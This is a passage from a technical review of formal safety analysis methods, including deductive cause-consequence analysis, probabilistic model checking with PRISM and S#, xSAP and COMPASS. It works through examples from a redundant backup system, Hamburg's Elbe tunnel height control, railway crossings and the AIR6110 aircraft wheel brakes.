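| Monitor fails, activation of A2 fails | The monitor switches off a working A1, and A2 stays idle | Monitor first |
| Monitor and S2 fail | The monitor switches off a working A1, and A2 has no input | None |
| S1 and S2 fail | Neither unit has any input | None |

In three of the sets, the monitor switches off a unit that was working. An analyst who thinks of the monitor as a safeguard that might fail to act could easily leave these sets out of a fault tree. S2 appears in three sets and S1 in only one, because A2 depends on S2 alone. The designers could eliminate two of the sets by connecting S1 to A2 as well.

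The last column comes from a further analysis that Güdemann and his colleagues published in 2008. For every pair of failure modes in a minimal critical set, the checker examines all the runs in which only failures from that set precede the hazard, and determines whether one of the two always comes first. The monitor and A1 are the clearest case. If A1 fails while the monitor is working, the monitor switches to A2 and enters its degraded state. A later failure of the monitor has no effect, so the pair is dangerous only if the monitor fails before A1 or at the same time. An ordinary AND gate cannot express this order, but knowing it is useful in practice. Engineers can concentrate on detecting the first failure, for example by testing the monitor while A1 still works, and put the system into a safe mode before the second occurs.

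The statement that no single failure is critical depends on how long the output may be missing. Güdemann and Ortmeier presented the eight sets in 2010 as the result of the formula above. But in his dissertation a year later, Güdemann reports that the formula gives only five, one of which contains the failure of A1 alone. The run printed by the checker shows why. After A1 fails, the monitor needs a moment to react and A2 needs another to start, and in between there is no output for one step of 10 milliseconds. The formula counts even this as the hazard. A variant from 2006, called adaptive DCCA, requires the hazard to become permanent:

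E(Γ̄ U EG(H ∧ Γ̄))

Here G means "from now on, always", so the formula requires a run that reaches the hazard and then stays there, still without any failure from outside Γ. This excludes the failure of A1 alone and leaves the eight pairs. The checker found them and their orders in about ten seconds. An engineer should choose between the strict and adaptive versions based on what the output controls. A gap of 10 milliseconds may not matter for a heating system, but it may be too long for some electronic controls.

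### Drivers in the Elbe tunnel

The traffic control at Hamburg's road tunnel under the Elbe can't be analysed without a model of its environment, which matters much less for the backup system. The tunnel had three tubes, and the city added a fourth with a higher ceiling. Vehicles more than 4 metres high may use only the new tube. If one heads for an old tube, the control system has to stop the traffic. Ortmeier, Thums and colleagues (2004) modelled the northern entrance in *Combining Formal Methods and Safety Analysis*.

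Neither of the control system's two kinds of sensor can identify an overheight vehicle's lane on its own. Light barriers detect only overheight vehicles but span all the lanes, while overhead detectors cover a particular lane but can't distinguish overheight vehicles from ordinary buses and lorries. When an overheight vehicle passes the first light barrier, the system switches on a second checkpoint for up to 30 minutes. This checkpoint has both kinds of sensor, so the system can determine the vehicle's lane. If the vehicle is on the left, the system stops the traffic. If it is on the right, the system switches on a final detector farther along, also for 30 minutes, in case the driver changes lanes later. The system counts the overheight vehicles between the first and second light barriers and switches the second checkpoint off when the count returns to zero.

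A model of only the sensors and the software couldn't express the hazard, which is an overheight vehicle in an old tube. It couldn't express a false alarm either. Leupolz, Knapp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of safety-critical systems with S#* that the control system has no record of its own false alarms. If it had the information that no overheight vehicle was on the left, it wouldn't have closed the tunnel. To recognise either error, the checker has to compare the controller's state with the actual positions of the vehicles.

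Ortmeier and colleagues therefore built a model from ten state machines running in parallel. Three represent overheight vehicles, three represent other high vehicles, two are timers and two are parts of the control system. An overheight vehicle can take 1 to 30 minutes to get from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers then used the checker to test whether the system always signals a stop when an overheight vehicle enters an old tube, provided no component fails.

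The system can fail even when every sensor works and the software follows its design. Two overheight lorries can pass the first light barrier side by side and interrupt the beam only once, so the system counts one vehicle. If the faster lorry reaches the second checkpoint after one minute, the count returns to zero, the checkpoint switches off and the final detector switches on until minute 31. If the slower lorry takes 30 minutes to reach the second checkpoint and two more to reach the final detector, it passes both while they are off. Its driver can then move to the left and enter an old tube without an alarm. Ortmeier and colleagues consider it very improbable that simple testing would have revealed this. They suggest either installing additional overhead detectors at the first light barrier or keeping the second checkpoint on for the full 30 minutes.

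The researchers also found a gap in a fault tree for collisions. The tree included only sensors that miss a vehicle, because false detections had seemed harmless. They translated the tree's gates into logical formulas and tried to prove that it covered every cause. The proof failed because a false detection can also lead to a collision. If an overheight vehicle has passed the first light barrier and a bird then flies through the second, the system counts the bird as the vehicle and switches that checkpoint off. The vehicle then passes the checkpoint undetected, and the final detector may also have switched off by the time the vehicle reaches it.

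To list failure modes more systematically, the researchers started from every conceivable combination of input and output signals and used rules to remove the incorrect ones. A simple switch with three input and two output signals has 8 × 4 = 32 combinations. One rule is that if the switch was off and someone presses it, it must be on afterwards. Breaking this rule is the failure mode "fails to close". The list is complete if every combination that the rules permit also occurs in the model of correct behaviour. In the tunnel model, an overheight vehicle has 20 signals and thus more than a million combinations, from which the procedure produced 13 failure modes. The researchers still had to judge which failure modes to include. They kept a vehicle taking longer than the timer allows, but dropped a vehicle suddenly appearing in the middle of the road, because that is impossible, and a driver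 ignoring the stop signal, because that obviously defeats the system.

Leupolz and colleagues later analysed the tunnel with DCCA and treated some driving behaviour as faults. Drivers in the model normally keep to the right and drive at full speed. The 13 faults are a missed detection and a false detection for each of five sensors, an overheight vehicle on the left, another high vehicle on the left, and slow traffic. There are 8,192 possible sets of these faults, and the program needed 35 checks and about one second to find five minimal critical sets for a collision. Each pairs an overheight vehicle on the left with one other fault: slow traffic, a missed detection by the first light barrier, the second light barrier or the final detector, or a false detection by the second light barrier, as in the earlier example of the bird.

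The set that contains slow traffic comes from the run in which two lorries pass side by side. The 2004 model treated lane changes and slow driving as normal driver behaviour, so this run made the empty set critical, meaning that the hazard could occur without any faults. The 2018 model counts these behaviours as faults, so the empty set is harmless, although the control system is the same. Both choices are defensible, since driving an overheight vehicle on the left breaks the traffic rules there. But a statement that a system is safe "without faults" means little until the reader knows what counts as a fault, which in the 2018 model includes a traffic jam.

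### Accidents without a failed component

Leveson objected that analysts who look only for combinations of failures will miss some accidents. Engineers developed these methods for mechanical systems, in which accidents often begin with a broken part. In systems with a lot of software, she argues, accidents can also arise from the interaction of parts that all work as specified.

Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Each level of a system limits the behaviour of the level below, and an accident happens when this control is inadequate. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a sufficiently accurate model of the process, and a way to observe it. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the corresponding analysis method. Analysts draw the controllers, including human supervisors, and whatever they control,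 and consider how a command could lead to danger, for example by coming too late or not at all.

The Elbe tunnel illustrates her point. When the two lorries pass the first light barrier, the system has a goal and a way to stop the traffic, but its model of the road is wrong because it has counted one vehicle instead of two. A failure logic model would show no failure. A conventional FMEA would probably miss the problem too, since each of its rows begins with a component failure.

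DCCA is less exposed to the objection because it starts with the empty set of failures. If the hazard can occur without any failure, the first check finds it, and the checker prints the interaction that leads to it. Ortmeier and colleagues found the case of the two lorries with an equivalent check before they considered any component failures. Unlike STPA, a model checker can explore every run of the model, including timings that no group of analysts would think to try.

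But the results are only as adequate as the model, as Habermaier notes, and the checker can find only the interactions that the model contains. If the model had included only one overheight vehicle, the checker could not have produced the run with two lorries. At the level crossing, a modeller who reduces the axle counter to "train" or "no train" removes the error that lets a train with 256 axles go undetected. In the model of the backup system, the hazard is missing output and sensors can fail only by giving no reading, so the analysis does not cover a sensor that gives a wrong reading or the wrong output that results.

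STPA also depends on what its analysts think of, but they can include factors that rarely appear in a state machine, such as a supervisor who has learned to ignore alarms. An engineer could use STPA to decide what belongs in the model, then have the checker search for combinations. For the tunnel, STPA might have led someone to question leaving out drivers who ignore the stop signal. The researchers were right that no light barrier can stop such a driver, but a city that wants to prevent collisions still has to consider how many drivers ignore the signal.

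## From critical combinations to hazard probabilities: 2007 to 2018

The eight minimal critical sets of the backup system show which combinations of failures can stop its output, but not how often to expect this. Engineers who had found such sets with a model checker usually went back to the cut-set formula to calculate a probability. The formula takes one number per failure mode, so it leaves out much of what the model contains, including the order of the failures, how long each one lasts, and what the monitor does in between.

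In 2007 Grunske and colleagues put failure rates directly into a system model, and the research projects AVACS and COMPASS later did the same. All three treated time as continuous. In 2010 Güdemann and Ortmeier published a version for systems that advance in fixed clock steps, as many industrial controllers do. Güdemann's dissertation described the method in full a year later, using SAML (Safety Analysis and Modeling Language), which the two had designed for it.

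### One model for two questions

In SAML, the engineer writes each component, part of the environment and failure automaton as a module with a few states, and all the modules step together. Rules determine when a module changes state and which state comes next. A rule can give one next state, list several with probabilities that add up to 1, or leave the choice open. One program translates the text for a model checker that finds the critical sets, and another translates it for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Because both translations come from the same text, the critical sets and the probabilities apply to the same version of the design.

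If the model leaves no choice open, it is a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state describes the whole system, for example "S1 silent, S2 working, A1 producing output, monitor normal". The chain keeps no other record of the past, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters. That is why the monitor has a degraded state, which records that A1 has stopped at some point.

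The two sensors at the level crossing illustrate the arithmetic. Each has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, with 100 hours between inspections. Each step of the chain lasts one hour, and there are three states: both sensors work, one is silent, or both are silent. With one hour left, the probability that both end up silent is 10⁻⁴ if one already is, and 10⁻⁸ if both still work. With two hours left and both sensors working, both can fail in the first hour (10⁻⁸), both can fail in the second (10⁻⁸), or one can fail in each (2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴), which gives a total of 4 × 10⁻⁸. Repeating the calculation for 100 hours gives 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, practically the same as the 0.01 × 0.01 from the cut-set formula.

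Now suppose the sensors suffer only from interference, which always clears after an hour. Both are then silent together only if both fail in the same hour. The probability of this is 10⁻⁸ for each hour and 10⁻⁶ for all 100. An engineer who gives the cut-set formula the probability that each sensor fails at some time in the 100 hours still gets 10⁻⁴, because the formula also counts cases where the sensors fail in different hours.

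### Failures over time and failures on demand

To put a per-time failure, one that can occur at any moment, into the model, the engineer multiplies its rate λ by the length of a step, δt:

p ≈ λδt

The backup system takes a step every 10 milliseconds, or 360,000 steps an hour, so a failure rate of 10⁻² per hour becomes a probability p of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per step. The probability that the failure has occurred within k steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches the usual 1 − e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter. Güdemann and Ortmeier find that even with one-second steps, the approximation error for this rate never exceeds about 5 × 10⁻⁷. It reaches that value after 100 hours, when the probability of failure is 0.63.

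The activation of the backup unit A2 can fail only on demand, and Güdemann sets the probability of failure at 10⁻⁷ per demand. If the failure automaton instead drew a random number at every step, and failures were permanent, it would make 3.6 million draws in ten hours. The activation would then have failed with probability 0.30 before the monitor sent its first signal. The automaton may therefore draw only when there is a demand, here when A2 is idle and the monitor sends its signal.

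This causes a timing problem because all the modules step together. In the step when the signal moves A2 out of its idle state, the failure automaton is still drawing its result, so A2 can't respond to it until the next step. Güdemann and Ortmeier solved this in 2010 by giving A2 an extra state, idle′, which it enters on every demand. The rest of the model treats idle′ as idle if the failure automaton has moved to "yes" in the same step, and as producing output if it is still in "no". But the engineer has to copy the transitions out of both ordinary states to the new one and adjust every module that refers to A2.

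In the dissertation, the extra state is in the failure automaton. The automaton starts in a state called "init" and immediately draws the result of the first demand, perhaps hours before the demand comes. When the monitor sends its signal, A2 reads the stored result and the automaton draws the next one. Drawing early doesn't change the probability, and the engineer can leave most of the system model unchanged. A demand in the first step can't fail unless all the modules are given an additional start state.

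Güdemann and Ortmeier chose fixed time steps because they suit clocked systems, whose parts all update at the same time. They add that per-demand failures are difficult at best to include correctly in continuous-time models. This matters for backup equipment, which sits idle until something else has gone wrong.

### The probability of a hazard within a time limit

The engineer then asks PRISM for

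P=?[true U≤k H]

P=? denotes the probability of all runs that fit the description in the brackets. H is the hazard and U means "until", as in DCCA. The bound ≤k means that the hazard must occur within k steps, and "true" means that the earlier steps are unrestricted, so any failures may happen in any order. PRISM computes the probability by repeating k times the kind of calculation shown for the two sensors, but with millions of states instead of three.

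The time limit is necessary because many systems run indefinitely. If a dangerous combination of failures has some chance of occurring every hour, it will occur eventually, so without a limit the probability is 1 for good and bad designs alike. The result also depends on the limit, and an engineer can't scale it up in proportion to time. For the two sensors at the level crossing, the probability of losing both permanently is about 10⁻⁴ in 100 hours but 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ in 200 hours, nearly four times as much. An analysis of a single train passing the crossing needs no limit, because nothing more can happen after the train has gone.

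Analyzing long periods takes a lot of computing because every time step requires a multiplication with a huge matrix. Ten hours of the backup system take 3.6 million steps of 10 milliseconds. Güdemann tried steps of one second, which cut the number to 36,000 and raised the result by only 1.3%. This test on one system suggests that coarse steps are accurate enough for a first comparison of designs.

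Some behaviour has no known probability. For example, the model of the backup system doesn't specify whether a faulty monitor switches to A2. The probability of the hazard then depends on how these open choices turn out, and PRISM calculates the highest possible value, written Pmax. Suppose that at some moment the hazard follows with probability 0.02 if the monitor switches and 0.001 if it doesn't. The maximum uses 0.02. An engineer who guessed that each happens half the time would get 0.0105, which is too low if faulty monitors nearly always switch. Using the maximum avoids this error, but the result can still be too low if the failure rates in the model are too low.

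Engineers would also like to know how much of the total hazard probability comes from each minimal critical set, so that they can spend money on the worst one. Calculating the probability of the DCCA condition for each set leaves out too many runs, because the condition excludes every failure mode outside the set, even one that played no part in the hazard. Güdemann and Ortmeier describe a run in which A2 fails briefly and recovers, then the monitor fails, and then A1. The monitor and A1 cause the hazard, but the calculation for that pair excludes the run because of A2's earlier fault. With the failure rates in the dissertation, at least one of S1, S2 and A2 has a fault in 26% of ten-hour runs, so the omission is not trivial. A correct calculation would have to exclude runs in which a failure outside the set contributed to the hazard, but include runs in which one merely occurred beforehand.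 Güdemann did not know whether this was possible without elaborate changes to the model. Engineers can still change one failure rate at a time and see how much the total changes.

### The radio-controlled crossing

Güdemann applied the method to a railway crossing that trains close by radio. An approaching train uses its measured speed to calculate how far from the crossing to send the command. Later it requests confirmation that the barriers are down, and it brakes if it gets none. A sensor tells the crossing when the train has passed, so that the barriers can open again. The hazard is a train on a crossing that isn't closed.

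Two of the six failure modes in the model can cause the hazard alone. The sensor can report that the train has passed when it is still approaching, or the odometer, which measures speed, can give a wrong reading that makes the train brake too late. The other four are dangerous only in pairs and add almost nothing to the total probability of the hazard.

The odometer is assumed to fail at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per second, or once every 4.6 hours. A train takes about 312 seconds to cover the ten kilometres of track in the model, so the probability of a fault on the way is 1.9 × 10⁻². The dissertation prints 2.5 × 10⁻², which would fit a journey of roughly 400 seconds, but the difference is too small to matter for the comparison with PRISM. With the dissertation's figure, the cut-set formula gives about one dangerous passage in 40. The maximum hazard probability PRISM computes for the same model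 is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, or one passage in 366,000, which is about nine thousand times lower.

Most odometer faults in the model are harmless, but the formula counts every one as a potential accident. A faulty odometer still shows the correct speed 38% of the time, and only 0.6% of faulty readings are too low by the maximum of 6 metres per second. The fault also has to be present at the right moment. The model runs in five-second steps, so an odometer fault has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in any one step. Multiplying this by 0.006 gives a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ that the reading is too low by the maximum in one particular step, which is already close to PRISM's total.

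An engineer can correct the formula by hand, for example by counting only errors of at least 4 metres per second, an option Güdemann mentions. Errors that large in the dangerous direction make up 6.7% of faulty readings, and counting only those lowers the estimate to about 1.7 × 10⁻³. This is still about 600 times PRISM's result, because the formula still counts a wrong reading anywhere on the ten kilometres. The engineer could also work out which part of the track matters, but the correction would then amount to rebuilding the model by hand.

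The model leaves open whether a train that isn't braking keeps its speed or accelerates, so the result covers the worst case. Güdemann was surprised to find that slower trains are more exposed to a false report from the sensor, because the sensor has more time to fail before they arrive. The full model has 21.5 million states, and the calculation took about 12 minutes.

### The backup system and the length of a fault

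The backup system needed a new definition of the hazard. Adaptive DCCA excluded short interruptions by requiring the output to be missing forever. That condition doesn't work for probabilities, because a run in which a temporary fault never ends is possible but has probability zero. Güdemann therefore added an observer, a module that counts consecutive steps without output and signals the hazard at the third. The observer makes no random moves and doesn't influence the other modules, so adding it doesn't change the probabilities.

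In this model, the sensors and A2 fail at a rate of 10⁻² per hour, and A1 and the monitor fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. PRISM calculates a maximum probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ that the output fails within ten hours.

To use the cut-set formula for the same period, we need the probability that each component fails at least once in ten hours. It is 0.095 for each sensor and for A2, and 10⁻⁵ for A1 and for the monitor. The eight minimal critical sets then contribute as follows:

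| Minimal critical set | Product for ten hours |
|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | 9.1 × 10⁻³ |
| A1 and A2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A1 and S2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Monitor and A2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Monitor and S2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A1 and monitor | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A1 and activation of A2 | 10⁻¹² |
| Monitor and activation of A2 | 10⁻¹² |

The sum is about 9 × 10⁻³, ten thousand times PRISM's result. Nearly all of it comes from the two sensors. Without that pair, the formula gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, four times PRISM's result.

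The sensor faults in this model are transient, and the failure automaton makes a new random draw at every step to determine whether one is present. A sensor that goes silent therefore almost always recovers after 10 milliseconds. Two such faults rarely coincide, and if they did, the interruption would be too short to count as the hazard. The formula nevertheless counts a fault of S1 in the first hour and a fault of S2 in the eighth as a combination.

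Real interference may last longer than 10 milliseconds. If both sensors fail at rate λ and each fault lasts for a time d, their faults overlap about 2λ²d times per hour. For the rate of 10⁻² per hour, this gives:

| Length of each sensor fault | Probability that both sensors are silent together within ten hours |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 minute | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Until the end of the ten hours | 9 × 10⁻³ |

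Faults lasting one second would raise PRISM's total by more than half, and faults lasting one minute would raise it almost fortyfold. If a silent sensor stayed silent, PRISM would also give about 9 × 10⁻³, and the cut-set formula would be correct. The ten-thousandfold difference therefore comes mainly from one assumption about sensors. An engineer who was sure of that assumption could have removed the sensor pair from the list and come within a factor of four of PRISM's total by hand. This is easy with two sensors and eight sets, but much harder when the importance of a fault depends on what the software is doing at the time.

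The figure that Güdemann and Ortmeier published for this system in 2010 is hard to believe. They used a rate of 10⁻² per hour for every per-time failure and a probability of 10⁻⁴ for a failed activation, and obtained 2.96 × 10⁻¹⁷ for one hour of operation, or one failure in almost four trillion years. Vesely and colleagues had called results of 10⁻¹⁶ absurd in 1981. A1 stops within the hour with probability 0.01, and the monitor's attempt to activate A2 then fails with probability 10⁻⁴, so a simple product gives 10⁻⁶ for this sequence alone. The assumed length of the faults may be responsible here too. If every fault disappears after a step or so, A1 or a second attempt at activation could restore the output almost at once. This is only a guess, but the result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

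### Fifty steps at the Elbe tunnel

The height control at the Elbe tunnel is a harder test for the cut-set formula because its sensors are switched off most of the time and the drivers' behaviour matters as much as the equipment. Leupolz and colleagues analysed it with S#, a tool in which the engineer writes the model as a C# program. S# runs the program from every state it can reach, tries all the random choices, and records the next states and their probabilities as a Markov chain. For collisions in the original design, the chain has about two million states and 617 million transitions, and the calculation took nine minutes. Random simulation would have been a poor substitute because it would produce about one collision in five million runs.

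Leupolz and colleagues assumed the following probabilities for each step:

| Fault | Probability per step |
|---|---|
| Overheight vehicle changes to the left lane | 10⁻³ |
| Other high vehicle changes to the left lane | 10⁻² |
| Slow traffic | 10⁻¹ |
| A sensor misses a vehicle | 10⁻⁴ |
| A sensor reports a vehicle that is not there | 5 × 10⁻³ |

They calculated the probability of a collision and of a false alarm within 50 steps, first directly from the model and then with the cut-set formula. The formula needs one probability per fault, and it isn't obvious which one. A fault could count if it occurs at any time in the 50 steps, or only if it occurs in one particular step. They tried both:

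| Method | Collision | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.45 × 10⁻² |
| Cut-set formula, fault at any time in 50 steps | 6.0 × 10⁻² | 1.07 |
| Cut-set formula, fault in one particular step | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.51 × 10⁻² |

The 6.0 × 10⁻² in the table is a correction. The paper prints 5 × 10⁻³, but its own inputs don't lead there. Over 50 steps, an overheight vehicle moves to the left with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 0.0488. The same conversion gives 0.995 for slow traffic, 0.0050 for each of the three missed detections and 0.222 for the false detection. All five critical sets for a collision combine the vehicle on the left with one of these other faults, so the sum is

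0.0488 × (0.995 + 3 × 0.0050 + 0.222) ≈ 0.060

The first product alone is 0.049, ten times the printed total. With the total corrected, the cut-set formula overstates the direct result by a factor of 300,000 rather than 25,000.

The false alarms are more instructive because any one of five faults can cause one on its own. Over 50 steps, the probabilities of these faults add up to 1.07, which is impossible for a probability. The sum counts some cases more than once, but even the correct probability that at least one of the five faults occurs is 0.72, thirteen times the direct result. Most of these faults do no harm, such as when a bird flies past a detector that is switched off.

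With the one-step assumption, the formula instead underestimates the probability of a false alarm, giving one in 40 periods of 50 steps, while the model gives one in 18. A detector that is active for several steps has several chances to raise a false alarm, but the assumption allows only one. The cut-set formula's "upper bound" therefore depends on the engineer's inputs. It can be too high to be useful when they cover the whole period, and is no longer a bound if they cover too little of it.

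Leupolz and colleagues give another reason for the differences. Fault tree analysts traditionally follow a "no miracles" rule, which means they don't assume that one fault will prevent the effects of another. The S# model allows such cases. For example, if the first light barrier misses a lorry, the rest of the control system never switches on, so it can't raise a false alarm.

Engineers mainly want such numbers to compare designs, so a constant overestimate would do little harm. But the overestimate isn't constant. Leupolz and colleagues repeated the direct calculation for three sets of improved conditions. The last column shows what the cut-set formula gives for the same conditions under the one-step assumption:

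| Conditions | False alarm, direct | Collision, direct | Collision, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 × 10⁻² | 2.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Light barriers with fewer false detections | 4.20 × 10⁻² | 1.95 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All sensors better | 3.79 × 10⁻³ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Drivers who follow the rules more often | 5.01 × 10⁻² | 1.57 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

According to the formula, better sensors would prevent one collision in twenty, but according to the direct calculation they would prevent more than three quarters. The formula's figure is low because slow traffic accounts for almost the whole sum. Slow traffic is common, but it leads to a collision only if the vehicles pass the light barriers in a particular arrangement, and the formula does not account for this condition. A city that relied on the formula would have decided against the sensors because it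 underestimated their benefit.

The comparison of four designs points the same way. Two designs do without the counter for vehicles between the first and second checkpoints and differ in how the software treats the sensor signals. "NoCounterT" tolerates inconsistent signals better than "NoCounter":

| Design | Collision | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.45 × 10⁻² |
| Two more sensors at the first checkpoint | 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.46 × 10⁻² |
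| NoCounterT | 1.56 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.23 × 10⁻² |
| NoCounter | 1.50 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.11 × 10⁻² |

The two extra sensors add almost no benefit under the assumed conditions, although they look like an obvious improvement. The two designs without a counter, NoCounter and NoCounterT, have the same critical sets for a collision, so the cut-set formula can't be used to distinguish them on that hazard. The direct calculation gives NoCounter a 4% lower risk of collision than NoCounterT but nearly twice as many false alarms. Most operators would presumably choose NoCounterT, since drivers who often see the tunnel close for no reason may stop taking the signals seriously.

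### Accuracy inside and outside the model

Güdemann describes the direct results as much more accurate than earlier estimates, and Leupolz and colleagues make a similar claim. This is correct for the model itself, because the Markov chain includes the timing and switching that the cut-set formula leaves out, and PRISM solves it almost exactly. But all these comparisons are between calculations that use the same assumed failure rates, and none of the calculations use accident records from crossings or tunnels. For example, if the true probability of a collision in the tunnel were 10⁻⁵, the direct result would be wrong by a factor of 50 and the one-step formula by a factor of ten.

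The inputs deserve at least as much attention as the method. Better drivers lower the tunnel's collision probability by a factor of 127, and the driver figures are the ones an engineer can neither control nor look up in a supplier's data sheet. The false alarm prediction would be easier to check than the collision probability, because the model predicts false alarms often enough that an operator could compare the prediction with a log of closures. A collision probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is too low to check this way.

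Güdemann also argues that the direct method needs no assumption of independence, because it automatically takes existing dependencies into account. This is true of dependencies that arise from the system's own behaviour, such as a monitor that activates A2 only after A1 has stopped, but not of shared causes that nobody has modelled, because each failure automaton draws its own random numbers unless the engineer links it to another. Suppose that one sensor fault in a thousand comes from a voltage dip that disables both sensors for a second. Such dips would occur 10⁻⁵ times per hour and stop the output with probability 10⁻⁴ in ten hours, over a hundred times PRISM's total for all causes. The engineer can add the voltage dip to the model in a few lines, but has to think of it first, as does an analyst drawing a fault tree.

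A pessimistic formula also leaves an unplanned margin for things the engineer forgot, which the direct calculation removes. Suppose an authority sets an acceptance threshold of 10⁻⁵ for ten hours of the backup system. The cut-set formula gives a hazard probability 900 times the limit, and PRISM gives one less than a tenth of the limit. The authority could defend approving or rejecting the system, but approval would depend on evidence that a silent sensor recovers within a fraction of a second. Leupolz and colleagues intend the direct calculation only as an addition to traditional analysis, for use early in development, when engineers are still choosing between designs and drawing a separate fault tree for each would be impractical.

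## Industrial use, standards and checks on the models: 2003 to 2026

The model of the backup system has at most 6,144 states, and the Elbe tunnel model has about two million. Industrial systems are larger, and every added component multiplies the number of possible states, a problem known as state explosion. In 2015, researchers at Boeing and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, published a model of an aircraft's wheel brakes with 467 variables. If each variable had only two values, the model would allow 2⁴⁶⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰, combinations. The brakes can never reach most of these combinations, but the rest are still too many for a computer to list one by one.

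### Searching with formulas

Model checkers can avoid listing every state by describing many states with one formula. In the backup system, "S1 is silent" describes half of the possible states, and a tool can work out in one operation what may follow from any of them. Older tools store such formulas as decision diagrams, which can become too large. Newer ones also use solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

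A solver can find minimal cut sets directly if the tool treats the failures as unknowns. At the level crossing, it might first find that the hazard occurs when the controller fails. The tool then adds the condition that the controller works, and the solver finds that the hazard also occurs when both sensors are silent. The tool rules out that pair as well, and the solver finds no more cut sets. Engineers used to add these conditions by hand and restart the checker after each cut set. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets*, call this work tedious and error-prone and present a method that automates it. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) describes a search that starts with the smallest sets, so an engineer can stop it early and still have an approximate list with known bounds.

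Stopping early is often reasonable. The wheel brake model has 261 possible faults, which form about 9.7 billion sets of five. If each fault had a probability of 10⁻⁵ and all were independent, these sets together would add at most 10⁻¹⁵ to the probability of the hazard. This bound would not hold if the faults shared a cause, because five failures could then be as likely as one.

The Trento institute's xSAP tool succeeded the FSAP tool of 2003. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes how the tool builds the extended system model automatically and generates fault trees and FMEA tables from it. An engineer can define a common cause, such as debris from a burst engine, and specify whether the resulting failures happen together or one after another. The tool assumes all other failures are independent. It can also write out the hazard probability as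 a formula, so engineers can try different failure rates without repeating the search.

Statistical simulation runs the model many times with random failures and counts how often the hazard occurs, so it doesn't need to store the states. A standard error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, or about 500 million runs for the tunnel's collision probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs by making failures more frequent in the simulation and then correcting the result. Simulation suits large models with fairly common hazards, but the result always has a statistical error, and a rare combination of failures may never occur in the runs.

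### Models made of components

Engineers can also divide the model by component. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is an industry standard for describing hardware and software together. Its error annex, an extension to the language, lets engineers give each component its own error model, which lists the component's error states and the errors it can receive or pass on. A tool then connects these models according to the system's structure.

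Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Spacecraft Early Design Validation using Formal Methods*, describe COMPASS, a toolset for the European Space Agency that uses a dialect of AADL. The engineer writes the normal behaviour, the error behaviour and the effects of errors separately, and the toolset merges them. In one example, a power system has two batteries. The active battery loses 2% of its full charge per time unit, and the system switches to the other when 20% is left. A monitor raises an alarm if the voltage, which is 4 volts plus 2 volts times the fraction of charge remaining, falls below 4.5 volts. A healthy battery reaches that voltage after 37.5 time units, but the system switches only after 40, so the alarm can sound when nothing has failed. An engineer could not find this false alarm with a model that described each battery only as "charged" or "empty".

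COMPASS began as a research idea in 2007, and by 2012 two pilot projects had used it on a satellite in development. One of the satellite models had nearly 50 million states. The work revealed many inconsistencies in early design documents. Bozzano and colleagues rate the toolset's maturity as laboratory-tested, which is well short of routine use.

Component fault trees give each component its own small fault tree, with inputs and outputs for failures, and a tool joins the trees. Höfig and colleagues found that engineers could locate the effects of a design change more easily. They also found that a missing input prompted a team to ask how another team's component could send a wrong signal. When the tool converted the component trees into the single classic tree that authorities still expect, the result was correct but hard to understand. The study did not measure time saved or errors avoided.

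Kaukewitsch, Papist and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions*, reported from Siemens that experts in industry still created most fault trees by hand. They generated trees for a fire alarm with three detectors and compared two programs for its controller. The first raises the alarm unless all three detectors report no fire, and the second raises it only if at least two detectors report a fire. If each detector independently misses a fire with probability 0.01, the first program misses it with probability 10⁻⁶, because all three detectors must miss it, and the second with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴, because any two are enough. The same model shows that the first program also turns every false signal into a false alarm. The method handled only simple logic without timing, so it could not have analysed the Elbe tunnel.

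### The brakes of an imaginary airliner

The wheel brake study started from AIR6110, a document that the engineering society SAE published in 2011 to show aircraft developers how to apply its guidelines. It follows the design of the brakes for an imaginary aircraft with 300 to 350 passengers. A computer controls the main hydraulic circuit, which brakes eight wheels. If this circuit loses pressure, a selector valve switches to a second circuit that the pilots control mechanically. An accumulator stores pressure for emergencies.

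Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, modelled the four designs in the document and a fifth of their own. They simplified pressure to whole numbers from 0 to 10, let each wheel either roll or stand still, and assumed that the accumulator never runs out. They used xSAP to generate fault trees for 15 undesired conditions in each design, with seven selections of faults and six limits on the size of the cut sets. Of the resulting 3,150 fault trees, 61 were still incomplete after ten hours.

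These are some of the results for the final design in AIR6110:

| Condition | Single faults that cause it | Pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheel brakes | 0 | 6 | At least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All wheels brake without a command | 0 | 1 | At least 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
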